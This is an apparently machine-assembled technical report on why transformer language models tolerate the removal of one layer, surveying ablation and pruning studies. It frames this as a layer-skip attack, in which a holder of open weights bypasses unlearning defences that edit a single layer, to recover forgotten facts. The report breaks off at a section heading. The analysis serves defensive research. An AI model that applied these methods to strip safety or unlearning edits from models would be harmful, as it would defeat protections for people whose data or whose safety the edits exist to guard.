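# Layer-skip attacks on language models: why removing one transformer layer often costs little, and what follows for defences that edit a single layer

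## What is a transformer layer, and what does skipping one mean?

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Nearly all current models are transformers, which compute this prediction using a stack of layers. The layers share one design, but each has its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Meta's Llama 3.1 has 32 layers in its 8B version and 126 in its 405B version, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

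A trained model often works almost as well without one of its layers. Engineers can use this to make models faster, but it also means that anyone who can skip a layer can bypass a safeguard that exists only in that layer. In *LUNAR*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) call this a layer skip attack and test it on their own method for making a model forget chosen facts.

### One token on its way through the model

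Given the prompt "The contract took effect in", the model splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called the embedding. In Llama 3.1 8B, each embedding is a list of 4,096 numbers. The vector for the last word, "in", then becomes a running total, as each layer computes an update from it and adds the update to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream does no computing itself, but it is the only way layers pass information to each other.

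A layer has two parts. The first, the attention sublayer, moves information between tokens. For example, it can add information from the stream of "contract" to the stream of "in". In the models discussed here, which generate text from left to right, a token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens. The second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, works on each token separately. It expands the token's vector, typically to four times its width, applies a simple nonlinear function, and shrinks the result back to the width of the stream. The matrix that does the shrinking is called the down-projection, and it is the one Shen and colleagues edit. Everything the MLP adds to the stream passes through this matrix, so editing it can change any of that contribution.

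Llama models, like most others, also rescale the vector to a standard size before each sublayer uses it, a step called normalisation. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, instead normalise after the sublayer (*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, 2026). After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, from which the model picks the next token.

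### The residual equation

Write $x_l$ for the stream as it enters layer $l$, and $g_l$ for everything that layer computes, attention and MLP together. Then a layer does this:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + g_l(x_l)$$

Skipping the layer means dropping the update and passing the input straight on:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l$$

Nothing else changes, and nobody retrains the model afterwards.

Adding up all the updates shows what goes missing. With $L$ layers, the stream that reaches the output step is

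$$x_{L+1} = x_1 + g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + \dots + g_L(x_L)$$

For Llama 3.1 8B, that is a sum of 33 vectors: the embedding and 32 updates. Skipping layer 10 removes one of them. The embedding and the updates from layers 1 to 9 stay the same, but layers 11 to 32 each receive a slightly different input, so their 22 updates change somewhat. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) explains that losing one term would hardly matter if the terms were numerous and independent. They aren't independent, and Gromov and colleagues expect that, in general, the mismatch between old and new inputs would do serious damage. The equation therefore makes it possible to skip a layer, but the mismatch stays small only if that layer was changing the stream very little.

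In a network without the addition, each layer replaces its input, so three layers in a row compute $f_3(f_2(f_1(x)))$. If the middle layer is removed, the third receives the output of the first, a kind of input it was not trained on. In a residual network, the third layer normally receives the sum $x_1 + g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2)$. Without layer 2 it receives $x_1 + g_1(x_1)$, which is most of the usual sum and has the same format. Normalisation before the sublayer also helps a little, because it cancels any change in the overall size of the vector, so only the change in direction affects the next computation.

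In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) ran this comparison on image classifiers. They trained a residual network of 54 blocks and a 15-layer VGG network, an older design without additions. They gave all the VGG layers the same width so that they could remove any of them. Then they deleted one layer or block at a time and tested each network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. VGG's accuracy fell to chance whichever layer they deleted. The residual network showed no noticeable change, except for a modest loss at the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution. One layer in 15 is a larger share of a network than one block in 54, but depth alone is unlikely to explain why every deletion reduced VGG to chance. Language models need their own measurements, since they may not tolerate deletions as well as image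 classifiers do.

A layer's update can also remove information from the stream. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons erase what earlier layers have written by adding its negative to the stream. Skipping a layer that does this leaves the information it would have cancelled in the stream, where later layers can use it. Skipping could therefore work as an attack on a defence that overwrites or cancels information at one layer, because the information may still be intact just before the layer.

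Some recent large models no longer fit the simple equation. DeepSeek-V4, an open-weight model (its developer has published the weights), keeps several parallel copies of the stream. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the update as

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)$$

where $X_l$ holds all the copies, $A_l$ combines them into one ordinary input for the layer $F_l$, $C_l$ distributes the layer's output over the copies, and $B_l$ mixes the copies with each other. "Skipping" now has two readings. One could drop only the second term, so that the mixing still happens, or one could hand on $X_l$ untouched. In a plain transformer the two come to the same thing.

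Kimi K3, a 93-layer model whose weights have been public since 26 July 2026 according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), departs further from the plain sum. Its layers use an attention score to combine the outputs of earlier layers. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes the general technique, in which the input to each layer is a weighted average of the embedding and the earlier outputs. The weights are learned and sum to one, so removing an output leaves open what happens to its share of the weight. Results on skipping need fresh tests before they are applied to such models, since the Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen2 models in the experiments of Shen and colleagues all use the plain sum.

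### Skipping, pruning and stopping early

Researchers use overlapping terms for removing different parts of a transformer. In this report, skipping a layer means skipping the whole layer unless stated otherwise. One can also skip only the attention or only the MLP, in which case the other sublayer still adds its update to the residual stream. A defence in the down-projection is part of the MLP, so skipping the MLP or the whole layer removes it, while skipping only the attention leaves it in place.

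How much performance a model loses varies a good deal with which part of a layer is removed. In *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It*, Tyukin, Dovonon and colleagues (2024) removed parts from the last layers of Llama 2, an older Meta model, and averaged its scores on four standard tests. The intact 13B model scored 58.5. Removing the attention sublayers from the last third of the layers lowered the score to 56.8, removing the MLP sublayers from the same layers lowered it to 48.2, and removing those layers entirely lowered it to 45.4. Most of the loss came from the MLPs, at least in the deeper part of that model. These figures are for cuts to a third of the layers at once, which is a much larger change than removing one layer.

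Permanent pruning deletes the layer from the stored model. Without further training, the pruned model computes exactly what the original model computes when it skips that layer. But pruned models are usually trained further. Gromov and colleagues follow pruning with a short round of fine-tuning, which they call healing, on 164 or 328 million tokens of ordinary web text. In their experiments, healing improved multiple-choice scores only modestly but restored much of the lost ability to predict the next token. Results for healed models therefore understate the effect of skipping alone, and results without healing are a better measure of what an attacker gains from it.

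Early exit saves computation by stopping before the last layers and sending the stream directly to the output step. Stopping after layer 20 of 32, for example, amounts to skipping layers 21 to 32. This is possible because the stream has the same format after every layer. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) relies on the same property to turn the stream after any layer into a provisional prediction of the next token. Early-exit methods typically choose how many layers to run for each input, using fewer on easy ones, whereas Tyukin and colleagues skip the same layers for every input.

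### Who can skip a layer

Skipping a layer requires control over the software that runs the model, and hence a copy of the weights. Security researchers call a person with this access a white-box attacker. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has it. A customer of a hosted model can only send text and get text back, and can't choose which layers run. The company that hosts the model could skip layers to make it faster, and a thief with a copy of closed weights could skip them too.

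Shen and colleagues' layer-skip test likewise assumes an attacker who knows at least all the weights, and they consider such attacks less of a concern for closed models. A white-box attacker has other options, including further training, but skipping a layer needs no training data and almost no computing power beyond what it takes to run the model.

### Forgetting, and how to measure it

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer gives out chosen information. The examples it should stop answering form the forget set, and those it should keep answering form the retain set. Shen and colleagues write that, ideally, nobody could tell the unlearned model from one trained only on the retain set. That is usually too hard to establish, so researchers compare the two models' performance instead.

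Experiments often use invented facts, since a model can't have learned them anywhere else. TOFU, a common test set, has 200 fictitious authors with 20 question-answer pairs each. If the forget set is all the pairs about one author, the model should lose those 20 answers and keep the other 3,980. PISTOL, which Shen and colleagues used for their attacks, has 20 contracts between made-up companies, with 20 pairs each.

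Skipping a layer raises two separate worries, damage to the model as a whole and the return of forgotten answers. Perplexity measures the damage. Take a text of $N$ tokens and let $p_t$ be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came at position $t$:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_t\right)$$

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1. A model that always gave it a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, the same as guessing randomly among four tokens. Random guessing over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens gives a perplexity of $V$. Gromov and colleagues report the average loss (the quantity inside the brackets) divided by $\log V$, so that they can compare models with different vocabularies. On their scale, 1 means random guessing.

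A model's perplexity on ordinary text would barely change if it recovered a single forgotten fact, such as a contract date. To test for single facts, unlearning researchers commonly use ROUGE-1 recall, the share of the words in the reference answer that also appear in the model's output. If the reference answer is "The supplier has offices in Lyon", each of its six words that appears in the output adds one sixth to the score.

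| Model's output | Reference words found | ROUGE-1 recall |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier has offices in Turin | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| I do not know where the supplier has offices | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| Lyon | 1 of 6 | 0.17 |

The wrong answer scores highest, the refusal scores slightly lower, and the only correct answer scores lowest. The example was chosen to make ROUGE-1 look bad, but Shen and colleagues, who use it as a stand-in for accuracy, found a milder form of the same problem. TOFU's reference answers are long and conversational, so a polite refusal that repeats the subject of the question shares words with them and scores points. PISTOL suits the measure better because its answers are short. When a question asks for the date of a contract, the reference is only the date, and a refusal that repeats both companies' names scores zero. Even in PISTOL, a model can guess correctly on questions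 with only two possible answers, and stray words can match by chance. A small rise in ROUGE-1 after an attack may therefore reflect no recovered knowledge, and checking this requires reading the answers.

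## How much does a language model lose when one layer is removed?

A language model usually loses little when one layer is removed, as long as the layer is not the first and the test consists of ordinary text or multiple-choice questions. Researchers have been removing layers from transformers one at a time since at least 2021, and removing the first layer has seriously damaged nearly every model they tried. In arithmetic and programming, removing a single later layer can also ruin a model's score, and the layers that matter differ from one model to the next.

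### Single-layer removals before 2025

Experiments from before 2025 tested models that are now several generations old, but established the pattern that newer results confirm or qualify.

In *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021) studied RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer model that reads a whole text at once and labels it instead of writing a continuation. They fine-tuned a separate copy for each of several language tasks, then skipped every possible run of one or more consecutive layers without further training. In many cases, skipping any one layer made little or no difference to the score.

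The first layer was the main exception. Removing it sharply reduced performance on some tasks, including CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) and STS-B (rating how similar two sentences are in meaning). Skipping several neighbouring layers did more damage than skipping one, and the number the model could lose varied by task. On MNLI and RTE, which both involve judging whether one sentence follows from another, skipping more than two neighbouring middle layers did heavy damage. On SST-2 (judging whether a film review is positive), comparable damage occurred only when three or four were skipped.

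In a related test, Phang and colleagues removed layers from the top of three models, as in early exit. A RoBERTa fine-tuned on Yelp reviews scored 95.5 without its top four layers, against 96.1 intact. ELECTRA, a similar model, did extremely badly after losing almost any number of top layers. Phang and colleagues suspect the models differ because ELECTRA learned to spot words that another model had replaced, whereas RoBERTa learned to fill in blanks. Both models have residual connections, so these connections do not guarantee that a model will still perform well after losing layers.

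Two years later, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) ran the deletion test on a model that generates text, as a side experiment in an appendix to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. They took Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 32 layers, replaced each layer in turn with the identity (which is the same as skipping it), and measured the loss on held-out text from the Pile, the collection on which Pythia was trained. Only the first layer was crucial, and removing any other barely raised perplexity. They believed that nobody had tried this on a transformer before, although Phang and colleagues had done much the same with RoBERTa. They plotted the loss for each missing layer on a chart that also has to fit the first layer's loss, so small differences among the other 31 are hard to see.

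Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) report the broadest of the older tests in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. The June 2025 revision covers 16 models from five families, including Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, with 12 to 48 layers and up to 6.9 billion parameters. They removed each layer in turn, ran the model on a million tokens from the Pile, and checked how often its most probable next token matched the intact model's. The two matched 72 to 95 per cent of the time.

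That range can't include the first layer, because removing it was catastrophic in every model. The damaged models spread their probabilities thinly over the vocabulary rather than getting stuck on one word. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding. The middle layers were robust throughout, but interfering with the last layer generally hurt performance badly on the study's three benchmarks. GPT-2 models were a partial exception, keeping most of their predictions when the last two layers were swapped.

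An "almost imperceptible" rise in perplexity and a loss of up to 28 per cent of top predictions can occur together, even in the same model. Suppose that the intact model gives two words probabilities of 0.31 and 0.30, and that without one layer it gives them 0.30 and 0.31. The top choice has changed, which counts as a complete miss in a measure of agreement. If the first word is the one that actually came next, the loss at that position rises only from 1.17 to 1.20. Perplexity averages over many such positions, so it can stay nearly flat while the model's top choice changes quite often.

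Skipping a layer may also exaggerate how much it contributes. Belrose and colleagues note that a network can come to rely on the average value of a layer's output as if it were a constant. Setting that output to zero then feeds unusual vectors to later layers, even if the output carried little information about the particular text. A large loss after skipping therefore shows that the model depends on the layer in some way, but not that the layer stores the knowledge the model has lost.

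In *Llama SLayer 8B*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024) removed one layer at a time from Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B to find the best place to add new knowledge. They tested the results on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, and on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell more when the missing layer came from the first half of the model than when it came from the second, a difference the Pythia experiment had not found. In these two models, then, someone who wants to keep the rest of the model's knowledge intact loses more by skipping an early layer. The results don't contradict the flat curve for Pythia, since the models and tests differ, but they make it unsafe to treat every layer after the first as equally dispensable.

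### Several layers at once, and repair afterwards

An attacker who skips one layer removes about 3 per cent of a 32-layer model. Researchers who prune models remove much more, so their results are only indirect evidence of what removing a single layer does.

Gromov and colleagues removed whole blocks of neighbouring layers from seven models with 32 to 80 layers. To decide which block to remove, they measured how far it turns the residual stream. With $x_l$ for the stream entering layer $l$, the angular distance across a block of $n$ layers is

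$$d(x_l, x_{l+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x_l \cdot x_{l+n}}{\|x_l\|\,\|x_{l+n}\|}\right)$$

The distance is 0 if the stream points in the same direction when it leaves the block as when it entered, and 0.5 if it has turned by a right angle. Gromov and colleagues averaged this distance over the last tokens of 10,000 samples of web text and removed the block with the smallest average.

As layers were removed, MMLU accuracy stayed roughly flat until it suddenly fell to the level of guessing. The fall came after removing 45 to 55 per cent of the layers in the Llama 2 models (around 40 of 80 in the 70B version), 35 per cent in Mistral 7B, 25 per cent in Phi-2 and 20 per cent in the Qwen models. Healing, a short round of further training, moved these points only slightly. Larger and deeper models tolerated more, perhaps because they have more layers to spare or because the smaller ones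 had been trained more for their size. Even the Qwen models could lose far more than one well-chosen layer before MMLU accuracy collapsed.

The choice of layers matters a great deal when the model is not repaired, or "healed", after the cut. Gromov and colleagues also tried the simpler rule of removing the deepest layers except the last. With healing, this worked about as well as choosing layers by angular distance. Without healing, the simpler rule made the accuracy of Llama 2 70B fall quickly towards chance, and the model's loss on ordinary text rose fast after even small cuts.

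Tyukin and colleagues saw something similar in Llama 2 13B, and their results show that the last layer can behave oddly. They skipped about a tenth of the layers at the end of the model without retraining, once including the final layer and once keeping it.

| Llama 2 13B | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 82.1 | 55.4 |
| About a tenth skipped, including the final layer | 71.3 | 54.8 |
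| About a tenth skipped, final layer kept | 78.1 | 27.1 |

Keeping the final layer helped on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a short passage. On MMLU, keeping it lowered the score almost to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The effect was much milder in the 7B model, which scored 41.4 on MMLU with the final layer and 46.4 without it. Tyukin and colleagues suggest that the final layer works poorly on the altered input it now receives. Gromov and colleagues advise never removing the final layer, because it changes the direction of the residual stream more than almost any other. The HellaSwag results fit that advice, but the MMLU results suggest that, without repair, keeping a sensitive layer and removing the ones before it can be worse than removing them all. Tests that remove one layer at a time can't reveal such interactions.

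*Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) tests every way of removing up to three of Qwen3-1.7B's 28 layers, 3,682 combinations in all. It reports that the best layers to remove depend on whether the model is then repaired with corrections, which were fitted on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A list of removable layers from the compression literature is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker can skip, unless its compilers tested the model without repair.

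### Multiple choice holds up better than arithmetic

Chen and colleagues used multiple-choice tests because their models scored zero on GSM8K and HumanEval after they deleted or inserted layers. In GSM8K, the model writes out numerical answers to grade-school word problems. In HumanEval, it writes short Python functions, which a program then runs and checks. They conclude that the altered models had lost the ability to reason logically, but they mention the zeros only to explain their choice of tests and do not distinguish between layers.

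*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports a more detailed test, in which each layer was removed in turn from instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models then solved GSM8K problems, wrote code for HumanEval+ (a stricter version of HumanEval) and summarised news articles. Removing some layers, such as early ones in Qwen and certain deeper ones in Llama, caused almost no loss, while removing others caused sharp drops in arithmetic or code. The layers that caused these drops varied with the model and the task, and differed clearly between Qwen and Mistral. So neither the zeros reported by Chen and colleagues nor the idea that any middle layer can be removed with little loss holds as a general rule.

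Part of the contrast probably comes from how the tests work. To score a multiple-choice question, the tester usually compares the probabilities that the model gives to the options, and a disturbance matters only if it changes which option comes out on top. A written solution consists of many tokens, and each mistake becomes part of the text from which the model continues. The agreement rates of Lad and colleagues give a rough sense of scale. If a model without one layer picks the same token as before 95 per cent of the time, and if the changes fall independently, the chance that a passage of $n$ tokens comes out identical is $0.95^n$:

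| Share of tokens unchanged | 5-token answer identical | 100-token answer identical |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 0.6% |
| 72% | 19% | practically never |

Real models should do better than the table suggests. Removing a layer changes their choice of word mostly where two words were nearly tied, so a fact the model predicts with high confidence should survive more often, and a solution can still be correct in different words. Short answers would still survive more often than long ones, which matters for security because an attacker who wants a contract date needs only a few correct tokens. That attacker may still get the date after skipping a layer whose removal ruins the model's arithmetic.

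Gromov and colleagues tested whether the deeper layers of Llama 2 70B matter for reasoning, or whenever the model writes at length before answering. When the model had to write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, its score again stayed flat over a wide range of pruning. Its GSM8K score fell with any amount of pruning, and so did its score on HellaSwag, where the model writes nothing. Length therefore can't fully explain the losses, and they took the results as initial evidence that pruning these layers harms reasoning.

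Their test of long answers is weaker than it looks, though. The intact model scored only about 43 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with about 69 per cent when it answered directly, so it had less to lose. A muddled chain of reasoning can also still end on the right letter out of four, but it will seldom end on the right number in GSM8K. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) puts more weight on the test method. It found that when models were scored by the probabilities they assigned, pruning most layers preserved performance and only the first few were critical. When the models had to generate text, middle and deeper layers were indispensable for reasoning and long-range coherence. The difficulty of the task and the way it is tested probably both matter, since hard problems usually need long answers.

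Skipping layers also lowers scores on some multiple-choice tests more than others. In the table above, skipping layers at the end of Llama 2 13B, including the final one, lowered its score by 0.6 points on MMLU and 10.8 on HellaSwag. HellaSwag scores usually depend on the probability of a whole continuation, so the test is closer to predicting ordinary text, which also gets worse as soon as the first layers are removed.

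Removing layers can even raise a score. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, Llama 2 13B rose from 36.9 to 45.3 when Tyukin and colleagues skipped the last third of its layers. They suggest that shrinking a model may make it more truthful. Given how much the model lost on the other tests, it could equally have become worse at reproducing misconceptions along with everything else. Because of this rise, the average across all four tests fell by only 13 points, while the average of the other three fell by 20.

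Researchers have tested the exact recall of single facts much less directly than arithmetic. The closest test in these experiments is LAMBADA, one of the three benchmarks that Lad and colleagues used, in which a model must supply the exact last word of a passage. The middle layers were dispensable there too. However, a LAMBADA passage contains clues to the answer, whereas the date of an invented contract is stored only in the model's weights. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers* locates knowledge and retrieval mainly in shallow parts of the model, which agrees with the larger MMLU losses that Chen and colleagues found after removing early layers. If this holds for individual facts, skipping an early layer could destroy some of the answers an attacker is trying to recover, while skipping a deep one would tend to preserve them.

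### Does the pattern hold for newer models?

The pattern broadly holds for dense models, which use all their weights on every token. The first layer is still essential, but the other critical layers are scattered. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026) lists the layers that mattered most when experimenters ablated them (switched them off). The table below numbers layers from 1.

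| Model | Number of layers | Most important layers under ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 1, 8, 12–14, 25 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 1, 7, 9, 18, 30, 31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 1, 2, 7, 46–49, 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1, 2, 3, 8, 15, 32 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 1, 14–20, 36, 74 |

Layer 1 appears in every row, but the final layer appears in only two, for Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B. Every model also has critical layers well inside the stack. In Llama-3.1-70B, these include layers 14 to 20, all in the first quarter of the model. Two models from the same family can have quite different lists. The ranking doesn't show how large the losses are, and removing the fourth most important layer from a robust model may still do little damage. But because the critical layers differ between models, a result from one model can't be assumed to hold for a layer at the same relative depth in another.

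The same paper also ranks layers by how much they change during fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of the full weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, layers 25 to 32 change most, and of these only layer 32 is also on the ablation list. Fine-tuning therefore seems to make its largest changes mostly in layers that the model could more easily do without. This would be a problem for a defence installed by ordinary fine-tuning, though a defence spread over eight layers could survive the loss of one.

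Some newer models mix two kinds of attention. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 18 layers with linear attention, a cheaper variant, and 6 with the full kind. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), the experimenters switched off all components of one kind at once:

| Qwen3.5-0.8B | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 48.9% | 35.0% |
| All 18 linear-attention components off | 25.0% | 0% |
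| All 6 full-attention components off | 21.4% | 0% |

Removing all six components of one kind hurt the hybrid Qwen model as much as removing all eighteen of the other, and either change reduced its MMLU score to the level of guessing. Llama 2 13B, by contrast, lost little when Tyukin and colleagues removed the attention from the last third of its layers. But the Qwen model is far smaller, and removing every component of one kind leaves no other layer able to do the same job. Single-layer findings may therefore not hold for whole groups of layers, and this result doesn't show how much a hybrid model would lose if only one layer were removed.

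The single-layer results above come from dense models, so the biggest gap in the evidence is mixture-of-experts models, which include many of the largest open-weight systems. In these models, each layer replaces the single MLP with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Skipping a layer slightly changes the input to every later router, which can be enough to send a token to different experts. The later updates would then change abruptly instead of drifting a little, so removing a layer could do more damage than in a dense model. But the experts may overlap enough in what they do that the change matters little. Finding out would require a layer-by-layer deletion test on such a model.

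## Why can the remaining layers carry on without it?

The remaining layers can carry on mainly because their input barely changes. By the middle of a model, the residual stream is the sum of many updates, so removing one leaves it pointing in almost the same direction. The middle layers also all seem to work with a stream in much the same format. Researchers have also proposed that information takes many paths through the network and that later layers compensate for what is missing. Evidence supports all four of these explanations, and they overlap considerably, but they lead to different predictions about the first layer, which models can rarely do without.

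### Many paths through the network

Veit and colleagues explained their deletion results on image classifiers by counting paths. At every layer, information can go through the layer's computation or around it, so three layers offer 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths from input to output. Substituting the residual equation into itself gives the stream after three layers in terms of the embedding $x_1$:

$$x_4 = x_1 + g_1(x_1) + g_2\big(x_1 + g_1(x_1)\big) + g_3\Big(x_1 + g_1(x_1) + g_2\big(x_1 + g_1(x_1)\big)\Big)$$

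The eight paths become visible if each layer does nothing more than multiply its input by a matrix $A_l$. The expression then multiplies out to

$$x_4 = x_1 + A_1x_1 + A_2x_1 + A_3x_1 + A_2A_1x_1 + A_3A_1x_1 + A_3A_2x_1 + A_3A_2A_1x_1$$

Each term is one path. The term $A_3A_1x_1$, for example, goes through layers 1 and 3 and around layer 2. Skipping layer 2 sets $A_2$ to zero, which removes the four terms that contain it and leaves the other four. With $n$ layers there are $2^n$ paths, and skipping any one layer leaves $2^{n-1}$. A plain network such as VGG has only one path, so deleting any layer breaks that path, which is consistent with VGG's drop to chance performance.

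Veit and colleagues argue that a residual network can tolerate losing half its paths because the paths behave like an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined. An ensemble gets worse only gradually as it loses members, and so did their network. With ten of its 54 blocks removed, its error was still only around 0.2, although about one path in a thousand remained. (They give the fraction as roughly a millionth, but $2^{44}$ is about a thousandth of $2^{54}$.) Shuffling the blocks also raised the error gradually.

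*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) supports this view by trading depth for width. A 14-layer image classifier with ten residual functions side by side in each block had an error of 6.42 per cent on CIFAR-10. Two 110-layer residual networks with the same number of parameters had errors of 6.61 and 6.37 per cent. A collection of shallow computations can therefore match the accuracy of a deep network, though this doesn't prove that the deep network works that way.

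Real layers aren't matrices, so the path count doesn't carry over to them directly. Layer 3 receives the whole sum at once, and its output for a sum is not the sum of its outputs for the parts. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* that the forward computation splits directly into a number of terms that grows only linearly with depth, which is four terms in the example above. To recover all $2^n$ paths in a transformer, they approximate each layer with a jet (a version of a Taylor series, cut off after a few terms) and collect the approximation error in a remainder. The remainder is zero in a linear network, but in general it does not vanish, however many terms one takes, so they describe the expansion as rewriting the network rather than approximating it. In their experiments, the paths alone can still come close to the full model's output scores,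 but this isn't guaranteed.

The paths also share weights, unlike separately trained models. Half of the eight paths above go through layer 3, for example, and Veit and colleagues concede that residual networks are "not strict ensembles". Their measurements suggested that training relies mainly on short paths. In a 110-layer network, most of the gradient (the signal that tells training how to adjust the weights) came through paths only 10 to 34 layers long. Littwin and Wolf (2016) argue in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* that deeper paths gain importance as training proceeds. If so, a trained model depends more on long paths than those measurements suggest.

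Path counting also can't explain why some layers matter more than others, because skipping any single layer removes exactly half the paths.

### Small updates to a long vector

A path matters only as much as it changes the final stream, so the size of each layer's update should be a better guide than the number of paths. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, measure it with a score they call block influence:

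$$\text{BI}_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x_l \cdot x_{l+1}}{\|x_l\|\,\|x_{l+1}\|}\right]$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the stream entering the layer and the stream leaving it. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the tokens of some sample text. Gromov and colleagues' angular distance uses the same cosine.

If a stream has norm (length) 50 and a layer adds an update of norm 5 at right angles to it, the new stream has norm $\sqrt{50^2 + 5^2} \approx 50.25$. The cosine between the old and new streams is 50/50.25, or 0.995, so the block influence, which is one minus the cosine, is 0.005. The stream has turned by less than six degrees. Block influence can understate the size of a layer's update. Here the update is a tenth as long as the stream, but the score is only half a per cent. Doubling the update to norm 10 roughly quadruples the score, to 0.019. An update that points exactly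 along the stream scores zero whatever its length, which is reasonable because normalisation cancels such a change.

Real models have layers with low scores. *FoldGPT* (2024) reports cosines above 0.9 for most intermediate layers in the models it examined. In Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B, the cosine stayed above 0.8 even across several layers in a row, but in the much smaller TinyLlama it did so across only two neighbouring layers. When Men and colleagues removed layers one at a time, perplexity tended to rise more for layers with higher block influence.

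Some of these small updates come from attention heads (parallel units in an attention sublayer) that do very little. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) examined heads that direct most of their attention to the marker at the start of the text, and found them concentrated in deeper layers. Removing these heads left accuracy close to normal, while removing other heads had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy.

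The usual explanation for small updates deep in a model is pre-layer normalisation, which rescales the input to each sublayer to a standard size. The sublayer's output therefore doesn't automatically grow with the stream, which is not itself rescaled and keeps getting longer. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives this growth simply. If $L$ updates each have norm 1 and point in independent random directions, the expected squared norm of their sum is $L$, so the stream has a norm of about $\sqrt{L}$. A later layer would need an update of about that size to overwrite what is already there.

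The table below applies this to a model whose embedding and updates all have norm 1 and are at right angles to each other.

| Layer | Norm of the stream entering it | Cosine between input and output | Block influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.707 | 0.293 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.816 | 0.184 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| 32 | 5.66 | 0.985 | 0.015 |

In this toy model, every layer adds an update of the same size, but the last one changes the stream's direction far less than the first. Training could compensate by giving later layers larger weights. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) note in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that weight decay, a standard training technique that penalises large weights, discourages this.

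The alternative, post-layer normalisation, rescales the stream after each addition, so each new update is added to a stream of standard size. Men and colleagues trained models with each design and found that a layer's input and output were more alike with pre-layer normalisation. But their post-normalised model became unstable after about 26 billion tokens, which shows why most developers choose pre-layer normalisation. In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) found that deep layers were weak in Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen models, and attributed this to pre-layer normalisation. The effect also limits how deep a model can usefully be. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), pre-normalised models stopped improving after 256 layers and were worse at 512.

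Growth of the stream can't be the full explanation. The toy model predicts a smooth decline, but Csordás and colleagues found something closer to a step in Llama 3.1 70B, where the updates stayed roughly constant in size relative to the stream through the first half, dropped sharply around the middle, and grew again in the last few layers. Training also makes a difference. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) studied models that start shallow and gain layers during training, and found that they generally made more use of their later layers than ordinary models. This was also true when the models used LayerNorm Scaling, a correction that multiplies each layer's normalised input by $1/\sqrt{l}$ to keep the stream from growing too fast.

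The theory also makes the last layer the most dispensable, and it isn't. Men and colleagues removed parts of the last layer of Llama 2 7B and measured perplexity on a sample of books:

| Removed from the last layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.60 |
| Attention only | 7.65 |
| MLP only | 12.35 |
| Whole layer | 13.37 |

Nearly all the damage came from removing the MLP. Men and colleagues suggest that this last MLP is effectively part of the output step, which turns the stream into scores for words.

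A bigger weakness of block influence is that a layer that barely turns the stream can still matter a great deal for some tasks. Men and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring layers of Llama 2 7B, 27 per cent of the model, without retraining. The MMLU score fell only from 45.4 to 44.0, but the score on XSum, a test of one-sentence news summaries, fell from 19.4 to 0.7, and the model could no longer write a usable summary. Averaging over many tokens also hides rare cases. A layer that does nothing on most text but supplies one contract date when someone asks for it would score close to zero.

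### A common format in the middle layers

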